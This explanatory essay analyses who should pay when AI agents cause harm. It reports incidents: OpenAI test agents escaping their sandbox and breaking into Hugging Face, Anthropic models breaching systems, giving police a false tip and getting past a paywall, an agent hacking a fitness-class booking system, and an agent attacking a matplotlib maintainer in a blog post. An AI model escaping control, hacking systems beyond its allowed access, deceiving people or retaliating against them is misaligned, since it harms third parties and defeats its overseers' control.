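State officials reacted first. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts from 14 other states told OpenAI in a letter to preserve its records and stop tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them safely. They thought OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. Gold (2026) reports in *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* that Alabama, one of the 15 states, had subpoenaed the company by 24 August. California, which had not signed the letter, sent its own subpoena in September.

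Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reported in August that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had escaped during testing and breached other organisations. Further incidents came to light in the autumn. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that an Anthropic model gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that one got past a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote counts.

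Three lawsuits followed in San Francisco:

| Filed | Who is suing | Whom they are suing | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit | OpenAI | An order against accessing computers without authorisation |
| 12 November | Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | A halt to further AI development |
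| 16 November | The state of California | OpenAI | Court-ordered changes, surrender of profits, and fines |

*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST's case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (LAist, 2026) describes the groups behind the second suit as online safety and consumer advocates.

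California alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning its conduct endangers the community at large, and that it misled people about the safety of its tests. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

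None of these suits would compensate Hugging Face, which is not a party to LASST's case and seems in no hurry to bring its own. In OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. As of early December, none of the three cases seems to have led to a ruling or a public settlement.

### Would Hugging Face win?

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would have a strong case that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, had turned off safeguards, and had learned on 5 July that agents controlled an internal service. It resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the problem it knew about, and that the agents then exploited a different, previously unknown flaw in another company's software. But usually only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it comes about. Lior's inference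 is also stronger here than in the freight case, because agents don't normally escape from a properly isolated environment.

Causation looks straightforward too, since the agents could not have broken into Hugging Face if OpenAI had stopped the test. Recoverable damage is harder to show. The agents obtained some internal data and four private collections of code, and Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems. Nobody was hurt, and it is debatable whether any property was damaged in the legal sense. OpenAI would surely cite a 2019 ruling by California's Supreme Court, after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, that local businesses could not recover purely financial losses by suing for negligence.

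California's anti-hacking law avoids this problem by letting the owner of a computer recover the cost of investigating a break-in, but the defendant must have accessed the computer "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's argument that OpenAI's staff caused the access either with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". The best evidence for this is probably the advice on 27 June that the test could continue. But suspecting that agents are misusing one's own systems falls short of suspecting that they will attack somebody else's. A court could quite easily find that OpenAI was careless but did not know. Hugging Face might then lose under both laws, because it could prove fault only under one and a recoverable loss only under the other.

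Product liability would not help Hugging Face much. The EU's directive does not protect companies, and the model that did most of the hacking never reached the market because it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The strictest rules therefore don't apply to a model while its developer is testing it with the safeguards off, which may be when it is most dangerous.

AB 316 stops OpenAI from pleading that the agents acted autonomously. OpenAI also can't blame an outside user, as Perplexity did against Amazon, because it was running the agents itself. It could try to share the blame with the maker of the flawed software, with Hugging Face, whose systems also had weaknesses, and with the people who had left their Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet. A court might reduce the damages for some of this, but it was OpenAI that set hundreds of agents to work on a hacking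 test.

The public lawsuits have better prospects because a state, unlike LASST, does not have to show that it lost money. LASST argues that it did, because it diverted staff and funds to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST must also show that OpenAI broke the law or acted unfairly.

The fines California is seeking from OpenAI would not go to Hugging Face. The state wants $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a very small sum for the company. If the court counted a million misled users instead, OpenAI would owe $2.5 billion.

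### The sold-out fitness class

OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and set the task, so Hugging Face would at least know whom to sue. But most agents involve several companies as well as a user. Axios describes an Australian case in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took another person's place.

The user wanted a place in a class he knew was full, but he may have expected the agent to join a waiting list or watch for cancellations, in which case his request was innocent. If the agent told him it had found a weakness in the booking system and he told it to go ahead, he is the main culprit and may have committed a crime. The developer built a model that would break into a computer to book a fitness class. The system provider gave the agent access to websites, apparently without a check that stopped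 this. Lior thinks the leading labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their own choices contribute to the harm.

The person who lost the place would find it hard to sue any of them in negligence, because missing a class is not an injury and the financial loss is tiny. But they presumably had a contract with the gym, which owes them a class or a refund whether or not it was at fault. The gym could then claim against the user, who has probably broken its terms of use. The user could complain to the provider, but he has probably agreed to terms that limit what it owes him.

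This chain of contracts would work reasonably well for a large loss, but when the loss is small, everyone has a reason to drop the claim before it reaches the end of the chain. The gym will refund the class and take the matter no further, and the companies that could prevent the next break-in may never hear of this one. An agent that did the same thing to 100,000 people could do a great deal of damage without giving any of them a reason to sue. Class actions and public regulators exist partly for this reason, but someone first has to notice the pattern.

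### Does someone always answer?

Present law does not guarantee that anyone will have to compensate a person harmed by an agent. Sometimes the victim can't find anyone to sue. Farrar describes the Harvard group's worry about agents that earn their own money and create further agents. If one of these caused widespread damage after its creators had lost control of it, regulators might struggle to hold anyone accountable under existing law. The victim of an agent built on a freely available model may face a milder version of this problem, knowing who made the model but not who is running the agent.

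A defendant may also be unable to pay. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs cite a warning in Anthropic's November filing with the US securities regulator that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. A small company could run out of money after doing much less harm. If a person won a S$1,000,000 judgment against a freight company with S$50,000 in the bank and no insurance, they would collect about S$50,000.

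In these cases the law fails to reach someone who ought to pay. In others the law works as intended and the victim still gets nothing. The clinic in the original story has a good chance of winning because the freight company was careless. But the company that cut its ruined shipments from ten in 10,000 to two was not careless, so if its agent simply made a rare mistake, a clinic that sued it for negligence would probably lose and have to replace S$1,000,000 worth of medicines at its own expense.

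## Who should pay when nobody was careless?

When everyone was careful, negligence law leaves the loss with the clinic, which had no say in whether the freight company used an agent. Any other rule would make someone else who did nothing wrong pay. Because nobody was at fault, scholars mostly ask which rule would best encourage people to prevent such losses.

Under each of the main designs, the loss would fall on different people:

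| Design | Who bears the clinic's loss if everyone was careful? |
|---|---|
| Negligence with a higher standard of care | The clinic |
| Strict liability on the deployer | The freight company |
| Strict liability on the developer | The model developer |
| Vicarious liability, as for an employee | The freight company, but only if a human buyer who made the same choice would have been careless |
| Joint and several liability | Any liable party the clinic chooses, if there is one |
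| Liability that shifts with autonomy | The freight company or the system provider, depending on who was in control |
| Legal personhood for the agent | The agent, out of its own funds |

### Which safeguards are worth buying?

Suppose the company uses its agent for a year, during which one S$1,000,000 shipment is at risk. Basic safeguards cost S$4,000 and reduce the chance of spoilage from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Extra monitoring costs another S$3,000 and reduces it to 0.3 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

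| Safeguards | Cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | S$0 | S$10,000 | S$10,000 |
| Basic | S$4,000 | S$4,000 | S$8,000 |
| Basic and extra monitoring | S$7,000 | S$3,000 | S$10,000 |

The basic safeguards are worth buying because they cost S$4,000 and prevent S$6,000 of expected loss. The extra monitoring is not, because it costs S$3,000 and prevents only S$1,000.

A company with plenty of money will make this choice under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, it buys the basic safeguards because without them a court would find it careless and it would face an expected bill of S$10,000. Under strict liability, it pays for every spoiled shipment, and the basic safeguards give it the lowest total bill. The remaining S$4,000 of expected loss falls on the clinic under negligence and on the company under strict liability.

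Courts could help the clinic somewhat by raising the standard of care. If they required the extra monitoring, the company would spend S$7,000 and the total cost would rise by S$2,000, but a clinic whose medicines spoiled anyway would still get no compensation.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends the negligence standard but would make it easier for victims to win against AI developers. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, such as theft, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. Ramakrishnan would also extend the developer's duty of care to some purely financial losses, which might let Hugging Face recover the cost of cleaning up after OpenAI's agents. The clinic would not benefit, because hiring a bad carrier is neither a crime nor a deliberate wrong.

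### Is the agent worth using at all?

The best argument for strict liability concerns the decision whether to use the agent at all. Suppose that using it is worth S$6,000 to the freight company. Under negligence, the company spends S$4,000 on safeguards and comes out S$2,000 ahead, while the clinic bears an expected loss of S$4,000. Together they are S$2,000 worse off than if the company had never used the agent. Under strict liability, the company would bear the full cost of S$8,000, so it would give the agent up.

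In principle, a court could reach the same result through negligence, by ruling that it was careless to use the agent at all. Ramakrishnan points out that judges sometimes do this. In an English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, one judge said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk, nobody should play it there. But courts don't ask whether a lorry driver's scenic detour was worth the extra danger to pedestrians, and they are unlikely to ask whether a purchasing agent was worth S$6,000 or S$9,000 to its owner. Ramakrishnan's reply works better for the release of a dangerous new model, which it was meant for.

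Strict liability can also stop worthwhile uses. Suppose the agent's bookings save other businesses S$3,000 that they don't pay the freight company for. The agent is then worth S$9,000 in total, but the company gets only S$6,000 of that and bears the full cost of S$8,000. It gives up the agent, and everyone together is S$1,000 worse off. This is probably the strongest objection to strict liability and one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence. It applies better to medical research than to freight, where customers pay for most of what they get.

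### Companies that can't pay

Strict liability gives a company less reason to be careful if it has little to lose. If the freight company has only S$300,000, that is the most it can pay the clinic. Without safeguards, its expected loss is 1 per cent of S$300,000, or S$3,000. The basic safeguards would reduce this to S$1,200, but the company does without them because they cost S$4,000 and would save it only S$1,800. It also goes ahead with a use worth S$6,000, because the clinic bears the rest of the S$10,000 cost.

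Negligence fails here too, since the company would rather risk losing S$3,000 than spend S$4,000 on safeguards. But it works for some slightly richer companies, because safeguards remove a company's liability under negligence and only make it less likely under strict liability. Safeguards are therefore worth buying for any company with more than S$400,000 under negligence, but only for one with more than about S$667,000 under strict liability.

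Ramakrishnan argues that the same problem affects the largest AI developers, because the worst harms could bankrupt any of them. In one hypothetical case, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety programmes, or do nothing:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total under strict liability | Expected total for everyone |
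|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Strict liability leads a selfish developer to choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would be far better for everyone. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to do more, because a careful developer might keep its $5 billion even after a disaster. That is right if a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But if a jury would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to stick with the basic one and risk liability. Negligence reduces the problem, and Ramakrishnan accepts that liability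 alone can't solve it.

### Should the developer pay?

Suppose the model developer could achieve the same reduction as the basic safeguards for S$1,000 per customer, by training its model to request approval before hiring a carrier it has no information about. The full cost of using the agent would fall from S$8,000 to S$5,000, so a use worth S$6,000 would become worthwhile.

In theory, it might not matter which company was liable. If the freight company were, it would pay the developer up to S$4,000 for the change, since it could then drop its own safeguards. If the developer were liable, it would make the change anyway and raise its price by S$5,000. But Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that the market will work this way, because a customer who can't predict what an agent will do can't easily tell what a safer one is worth.

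Herbosch would make developers strictly liable for the harm their agents cause. A developer would not pay in full, however, if the harm resulted from a deployer's free and well-informed decision, or if the agent brought large benefits to people who don't pay for it. In the second case, society would share the cost, perhaps through insurance or subsidies. Deployers would be liable in negligence, with a duty of care that rises as they learn more about the agent. For a simple agent whose limits the developer has explained, this duty could come close to strict liability. Victims who never chose to deal with the agent could claim against both the developer and the deployer.

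This scheme gives developers a reason to explain their agents, because a better-informed customer takes on more of the liability. The exception for informed decisions is also important because a developer doesn't know whether its customers are shipping medicines or umbrellas. If the developer always had to pay, umbrella shippers would help pay for spoiled medicines through higher prices, and the freight company would have no reason to spend S$500 labelling its cargo, even if that prevented S$2,000 of expected loss.

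In the freight case, the developer should bear the loss if it could have prevented it more cheaply than anyone else and didn't. The freight company should bear the risk that remains after a sensible fix, because it decides what to ship and whether an agent is worth using. The clinic can't be expected to know who had the cheapest fix, so it should be able to claim from the company that arranged its transport, which can then pursue the developer.

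### Whoever runs the model

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online post written soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, proposes a simpler rule. Whoever runs a model would be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. Anthropic would be liable when it runs its model Claude on Google's hardware. Google would be liable when it runs Kimi, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and a person who runs DeepSeek at home would be liable for what it does.

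This has the big advantage of identifying a defendant without an inquiry into who was careless. A company also couldn't escape liability by choosing an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) and blaming whoever released it. The post also argues that making one party fully responsible encourages it to reduce harm instead of producing paperwork to show that it wasn't at fault.

But the party that runs a model is often not the one that put the agent to work. If the purchasing agent used a model on the developer's servers, the developer would pay for the spoiled medicines. The freight company would pay if it ran an open-weight model on its own computers, even if it gave the agent the same goal and the same access to its bank account.

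Open-weight models also make it easier to put a model in the hands of someone who can't pay. One person replied to the post that anyone who wanted to run a risky model could set up a company to do it and keep their own money out of it. The developer that released the model would owe nothing, even if it could have made the model much safer for S$1,000. Making the developer pay for everything isn't obviously right either, since users can remove its safeguards. Ramakrishnan warns that claims over models that others have altered might make open release too expensive.

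The post would also apply its rule to crimes, using the agent's intent where no human had any. This would fill the gap in fraud law for an agent that lies unprompted, but it goes too far. Another reply observes that a dog's owner should pay for the stitches when the dog bites someone, but shouldn't be punished as if the owner had done the biting. Under the rule, a private person could go to prison, while a large company would usually just pay a fine. The post's case for compensation is much stronger.

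### Treating the agent like an employee

If a human buyer at the freight company carelessly hires a bad carrier, the company is vicariously liable, even if it trained and supervised the buyer well. Some scholars, including Lior, would extend this rule to AI agents, which would stop companies from reducing their liability by replacing staff with software.

In a 2024 essay, the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions. They argue that people and companies who use such agents should owe at least as much care as if they had used human ones. Since software has no intentions, Ayres and Balkin would judge the humans behind it by objective standards such as reasonable care. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, also starts from the law and economics of human agents, but doubts that the usual ways of controlling them will work for AI. Bonuses,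 monitoring and the threat of dismissal may fail with software that acts very fast and is hard to interpret, so Kolt wants new ways to make agents visible as well as rules on liability.

Vicarious liability would be a compromise for the clinic. If a careful human buyer would have rejected the carrier, the freight company pays, however thoroughly it tested its agent. If a careful buyer would also have hired the carrier, the clinic bears the loss, as it would have before AI agents existed. This seems fairer than ordinary negligence, because the clinic is no worse off when the freight company replaces a human buyer with an AI agent.

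The main difficulty is deciding what counts as carelessness in a machine. For now, a court can compare a purchasing agent with a human buyer. But Ramakrishnan describes a future in which nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model. If a court then asked whether the model does worse than doctors normally do, the model would always pass, because the doctors would be making the same mistakes. Other agents have no human equivalent, such as an assistant that runs a whole house and accidentally burns it down.

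Vicarious liability might also not cover an agent that strays from its job. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. An agent can also behave reasonably when its developer hasn't, for example by telling someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because the developer gave it a bad database. Vicarious liability alone would let that developer off, so it would have to work alongside negligence.

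### When several companies are liable

Joint and several liability determines what happens once several companies are liable, not which companies are liable. Suppose a court has held all three companies behind the booking liable and divided responsibility 70–20–10. The freight company, whose share is 70%, has only S$300,000.

| | Fair share | Pays if each owes only its share | Pays under joint and several liability |
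|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company | S$700,000 | S$300,000 | S$300,000 |
| System provider | S$200,000 | S$200,000 | S$467,000 |
| Model developer | S$100,000 | S$100,000 | S$233,000 |
| **Clinic's remaining loss** | S$0 | S$400,000 | S$0 |

The last column assumes that the provider and the developer split the shortfall in proportion to their shares. Under a different rule, the clinic could demand the whole sum from either company and leave the two to settle the division between themselves. That rule suits cases involving AI agents because the companies, unlike the clinic, have the logs and contracts needed to work out who did what.

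The objection is that a company can end up paying the shares of others who can't pay. If the system provider had no money either, the developer would owe S$700,000 despite bearing only a tenth of the responsibility. A developer with thousands of small customers might respond by refusing to serve any that couldn't pay their own share. That would be hard on small firms, though it might be better than letting them impose risks on clinics.

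### The rule for self-driving cars

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes responsibility depend on whether the person or the car is driving. A car needs official authorisation before it can legally drive itself, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as dangerous driving. They must stay fit to drive, and they become responsible again if the car signals them to take over and gives them enough time to do so. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

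An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim without anyone having to prove carelessness. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who is liable.

This approach has the advantage of matching responsibility to control. People who are legally allowed to stop watching the road aren't blamed for not watching it, which avoids creating the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

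A car's owner can't make it more autonomous than the authorities allow, but the freight company decides how much freedom its purchasing agent has. If liability moved to the system provider whenever the company stopped requiring approvals, the company could get rid of both its liability and the cost of an overseer. The Act also measures cars against careful and competent human drivers, and there is no similar official test for an agent that books lorries. The insurance rule would be easier to apply to purchasing agents, because the insurer pays the victim first and the argument about control is left until later.

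### Agents with their own money

The law could also make the agent a legal person, like a company, so that it could own money and the clinic could sue it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. Herbosch cites a later proposal by Alicia Lai to model AI systems' legal status on that of corporations.

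Personhood is most appealing for agents that earn their own money and have no owner anyone can find. A court could order such an agent to pay the victim from its earnings. But an agent that has escaped its owner might not register with the authorities or keep its money where a court could seize it.

If the agent does have an owner, personhood could protect the owner at the victim's expense. Suppose the freight company put S$50,000 into its agent and owed nothing beyond that. The basic safeguards would cut the company's expected loss from S$500 to S$200, so it would not spend S$4,000 on them. Requiring the company to put in S$1,000,000 would solve the problem, but legislators could just as well require it to set aside that sum without making its software a legal person.

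The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposes in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) to apply product liability to AI models instead of recognising them as legal persons. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against such recognition for AI systems.

### Catastrophes

The case for strict liability on developers is stronger when the possible harm is enormous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Both activities are uncommon, dangerous even when done carefully, and already subject to strict liability.

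Weil's full scheme, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises it, adds compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. Because no developer could pay for the largest disasters afterwards, Weil would use punitive damages to charge for the risk earlier, in smaller cases that might have ended much worse. Suppose one agent escape in 1,000 would do $10 billion of damage and the rest $1 million each. An extra charge of about $10 million in each smaller case would cover the risk of the big one. But nobody knows the odds, and if they were one in a million, the right extra charge would be about $10,000.

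In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes holding the user of an advanced model and the company hosting it jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using the model. Porcaro concedes that courts have usually reserved the ultrahazardous label for activities that threaten physical injury or damage, so a data theft such as the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

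The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states that would remove some of this uncertainty. According to the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), it would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable when those models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would also void contracts that make other companies cover a developer's liability. It exempts deployers and would not help the clinic, whose loss is far too small to qualify.

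Ramakrishnan's most worrying objection is that liability may discourage developers from looking for dangers. A developer that tests its model and discovers a risk creates evidence that future victims can use to show that the model caused their injuries and that the developer knew it might, which could lead to punitive damages. Discouraging these tests would be a serious problem because society depends heavily on the leading developers to discover what their own models can do.

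One reply to the no-fault post argues that strict liability would solve this, because evidence of carelessness would no longer matter. Ramakrishnan thinks it might make part of the problem worse. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs showing that a hacker used it, while a hacker who downloads the model leaves no such record. Both negligence and strict liability therefore give the developer a selfish reason to release the weights. But negligence also discourages release, because a court might find the release itself careless, and strict liability lacks that deterrent. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate harm, and personal liability for directors who never hired independent evaluators before a catastrophe, but concludes that governments also need the power to inspect developers before anything goes wrong.

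Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and former White House adviser, is more sceptical of leaving AI safety to the courts. In 2025 Ball proposed that private bodies, supervised by government, certify developers that volunteer. In return, those developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model. Developers would then know the rules in advance instead of waiting for a jury to decide years later what they should have done. But victims would lose a claim against the party most likely to be able to pay, and would depend on the certifiers being strict. Kevin Frazier, another sceptic, thinks norms for AI are still too new for existing tort law to be a reliable guide, and favours a moratorium on state AI rules. Weil (2025) replies in *The case for AI liability* that a moratorium would remove an emerging form of accountability and put nothing in its place.

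### Pending bills

Legislators have not agreed on any of these designs. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to covering everyday agents. It would let consumers have agents act for them on large online platforms and would require the agents' providers to register with the US Federal Trade Commission. Agents would have to follow their users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and act with ordinary prudence. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than the user expected, the bill leaves open whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider should pay.

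Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and seems not to have moved since. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system, but could ask a court to drop them from the case if the developer was available and solvent. This is a sensible way to protect small deployers without leaving the victim unpaid. *S. 2081* (2025), a US Senate bill from the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would instead give some developers immunity from civil claims. Neither bill has become law.

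The clinic would have most reason to watch the CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's October report, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). A separate draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI firms but override state AI laws, according to Stan's September report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The effect on victims would depend on whether the new duty was stricter than the state rules it replaced. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and are preparing further bills on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

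New Jersey's bill A5607 goes further, since a chatbot provider could be liable for a user's injury even if it had taken all reasonable care. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that the bill was still before an Assembly committee in mid-November. It protects users, so it would not cover a clinic that had never used the product. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) would instead excuse a developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the Illinois bill was unlikely to pass.

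The argument over the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive has started again. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring back AI liability rules. One Green member said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in their house.

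## What must be in place before someone can be made to answer?

No liability rule helps a clinic that can't find out whose agent made the booking. Even a good rule does little if the person named as accountable had no power over the agent, if nobody has the money to pay, or if nobody is required to read the clinic's complaint.

### One booking, three agents

Suppose that the purchasing agent passes its work on instead of booking the carrier itself. The operations manager tells it to ship the medicines cheaply, keep them cold and spend no more than S$20,000. It finds a brokerage agent, run by a second firm, which compares carriers. The brokerage agent hands the job to a booking agent, run by a third firm, which fills in a carrier's order form and describes the cargo as "general goods". The truck has no refrigeration, and the medicines spoil. The clinic's lawyer then works backwards from the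 carrier:

| Link | What the lawyer finds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier to booking agent | An order from the third firm's account | On whose behalf the firm was acting |
| Booking agent to brokerage agent | A request from the second firm | Which customer it was for, and whether it mentioned refrigeration |
| Brokerage agent to purchasing agent | A request from the freight company's software | Who authorised it, and within what limits |
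| Purchasing agent to manager | The manager's instruction | Any human decision to use the other two agents |

The words "keep cold" got lost at one of two handovers, but the clinic can't prove which. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that liability rules still assume a single agent whose developer and user are easy to identify. When agents choose one another while they run, no human picks the combination, and the deployer may not know which agents worked for it.

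Srinivasan also thinks California's AB 316 leaves it unclear which of several companies can no longer use the excuse that the AI acted alone. This seems wrong, since the statute applies to both developers and users. But if each company blamed another, the clinic would have no evidence to reply with.

Signed delegation records could repair the chain of delegation. Each record carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The manager signs a statement that the purchasing agent may book refrigerated transport for up to S$20,000 this month. When the agent passes the job on, it signs a second statement, no broader than the first, and attaches the first. The brokerage agent does the same. Before accepting the order, the carrier can check that the statements lead back to the freight company and that the order stays within their limits,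 which would rule out an unrefrigerated truck.

These records show who granted what authority, but not whether granting it was sensible. They also matter only if carriers refuse orders that lack them, and a carrier that wants the business has little reason to refuse.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a bargain that might help, at least on online platforms. A platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent's user had given it explicit authority that the user could revoke and others could audit, but it could refuse agents that did not meet this standard. Developers would then have a commercial reason to support records of this authority, although the evidence for this is an economic model, not a trial.

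The US standards agency NIST made agent identity a research priority in February 2026, but Srinivasan notes that there is still no legal duty to use the existing tools. Srinivasan would require a log at every handover recording which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Another suggestion is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears the main responsibility, which in this case would be the firm that built the purchasing agent. It would make more sense to start with the freight company, because the clinic can name it without any logs and it let its agent hire others.

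### Working out the cause afterwards

Ordinary logs make poor evidence because the firms that keep them can edit them. Audita, the system that Du and Chen use to grade responsibility among several agents, is meant to solve this and then work out who caused what:

1. Each agent signs every message it sends and lists the earlier messages it is acting on.
2. At regular intervals, the system seals the latest messages with a code computed from all of them. Everyone involved holds a copy of the code, so they can detect later changes.
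3. After an accident, the system sets aside any command whose effects never reached the outcome.
4. It re-runs the incident without the remaining commands, to find out which of them made a difference.
5. It checks whether the agents that sent those commands broke a duty that someone had registered for them in advance.

An agent counts as culpable only if it broke a duty and this made a difference. Failing to send a required "halt" counts too.

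Du and Chen first tried this on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, with some faults planted. They measured how far each method's answer was from the correct division of responsibility, so a perfect score was zero. A language model that read the log and named a culprit had an average error of 0.589, while the version of Audita that could run in real use had an average error of 0.159. At least 95 per cent of the failures had no single culprit, because one agent had made a mistake and another had failed in its duty when combining the answers.

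Du and Chen simulated accidents in a robot-run facility, modelled on 42 public records of real ones. Three hundred of the simulated accidents were nobody's fault. Audita found no culprit in any of them, but the language models named one every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none". When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned log, an innocent party got the blame in all 450 trials. The same forgeries had no effect on the signed log.

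These scores show only that Audita applies its definition of responsibility accurately, because the "correct" answers rest on the same definition. They do not show that a court should accept it. The findings also depend heavily on which duties are chosen. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct and kept the facts the same, the finding of culpability flipped in about 70 per cent of cases. If nobody had registered a duty to pass on "keep cold", no agent in the clinic's chain would have broken one.

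The method also requires re-running the incident exactly, which is difficult with commercial models that run on their developers' servers. On 184 logs that nobody could re-run, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 41 per cent of the time, no better than the language models. At most, the method can establish which key signed a message, so somebody still has to know which person or company the key belongs to.

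### An agent with no known owner

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the code because the project does not accept contributions from agents acting alone. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which he wrote while the agent was still active and nobody had claimed it.

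The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They called the agent a "social experiment" and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it in advance. When the agent told them about comments on its code, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent wrote the attack without direction at 75 per cent, but nobody can verify the operator's account.

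Even if the account is true, the operator deserves some blame for telling the agent not to consult them and for leaving it running for days after the attack. But they chose what to explain and when, and faced no consequences under their own name.

In *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, Manita and Amari (2026) compared the AI policies of six open-source organisations. Only matplotlib and LLVM, a project that makes tools for programmers, deal explicitly with agents that act alone, and both ban them. The other four hold "the contributor" responsible, which doesn't help when there is no human contributor. MJ Rathbun also sent code to one of these four, the mathematics library SymPy, whose policy assumed that a person was operating the AI. Someone warned on the project's mailing list that with an agent, "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita, who is involved in the project,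 proposed an amendment, but SymPy closed the proposal without adopting it, and the policy still had this gap in May.

Matplotlib's ban allowed maintainers to reject the code but not to find the operator. None of the six policies covers an agent that retaliates against a maintainer. To reach operators, a website has to identify them before their agents act, because afterwards they have a strong reason to hide.

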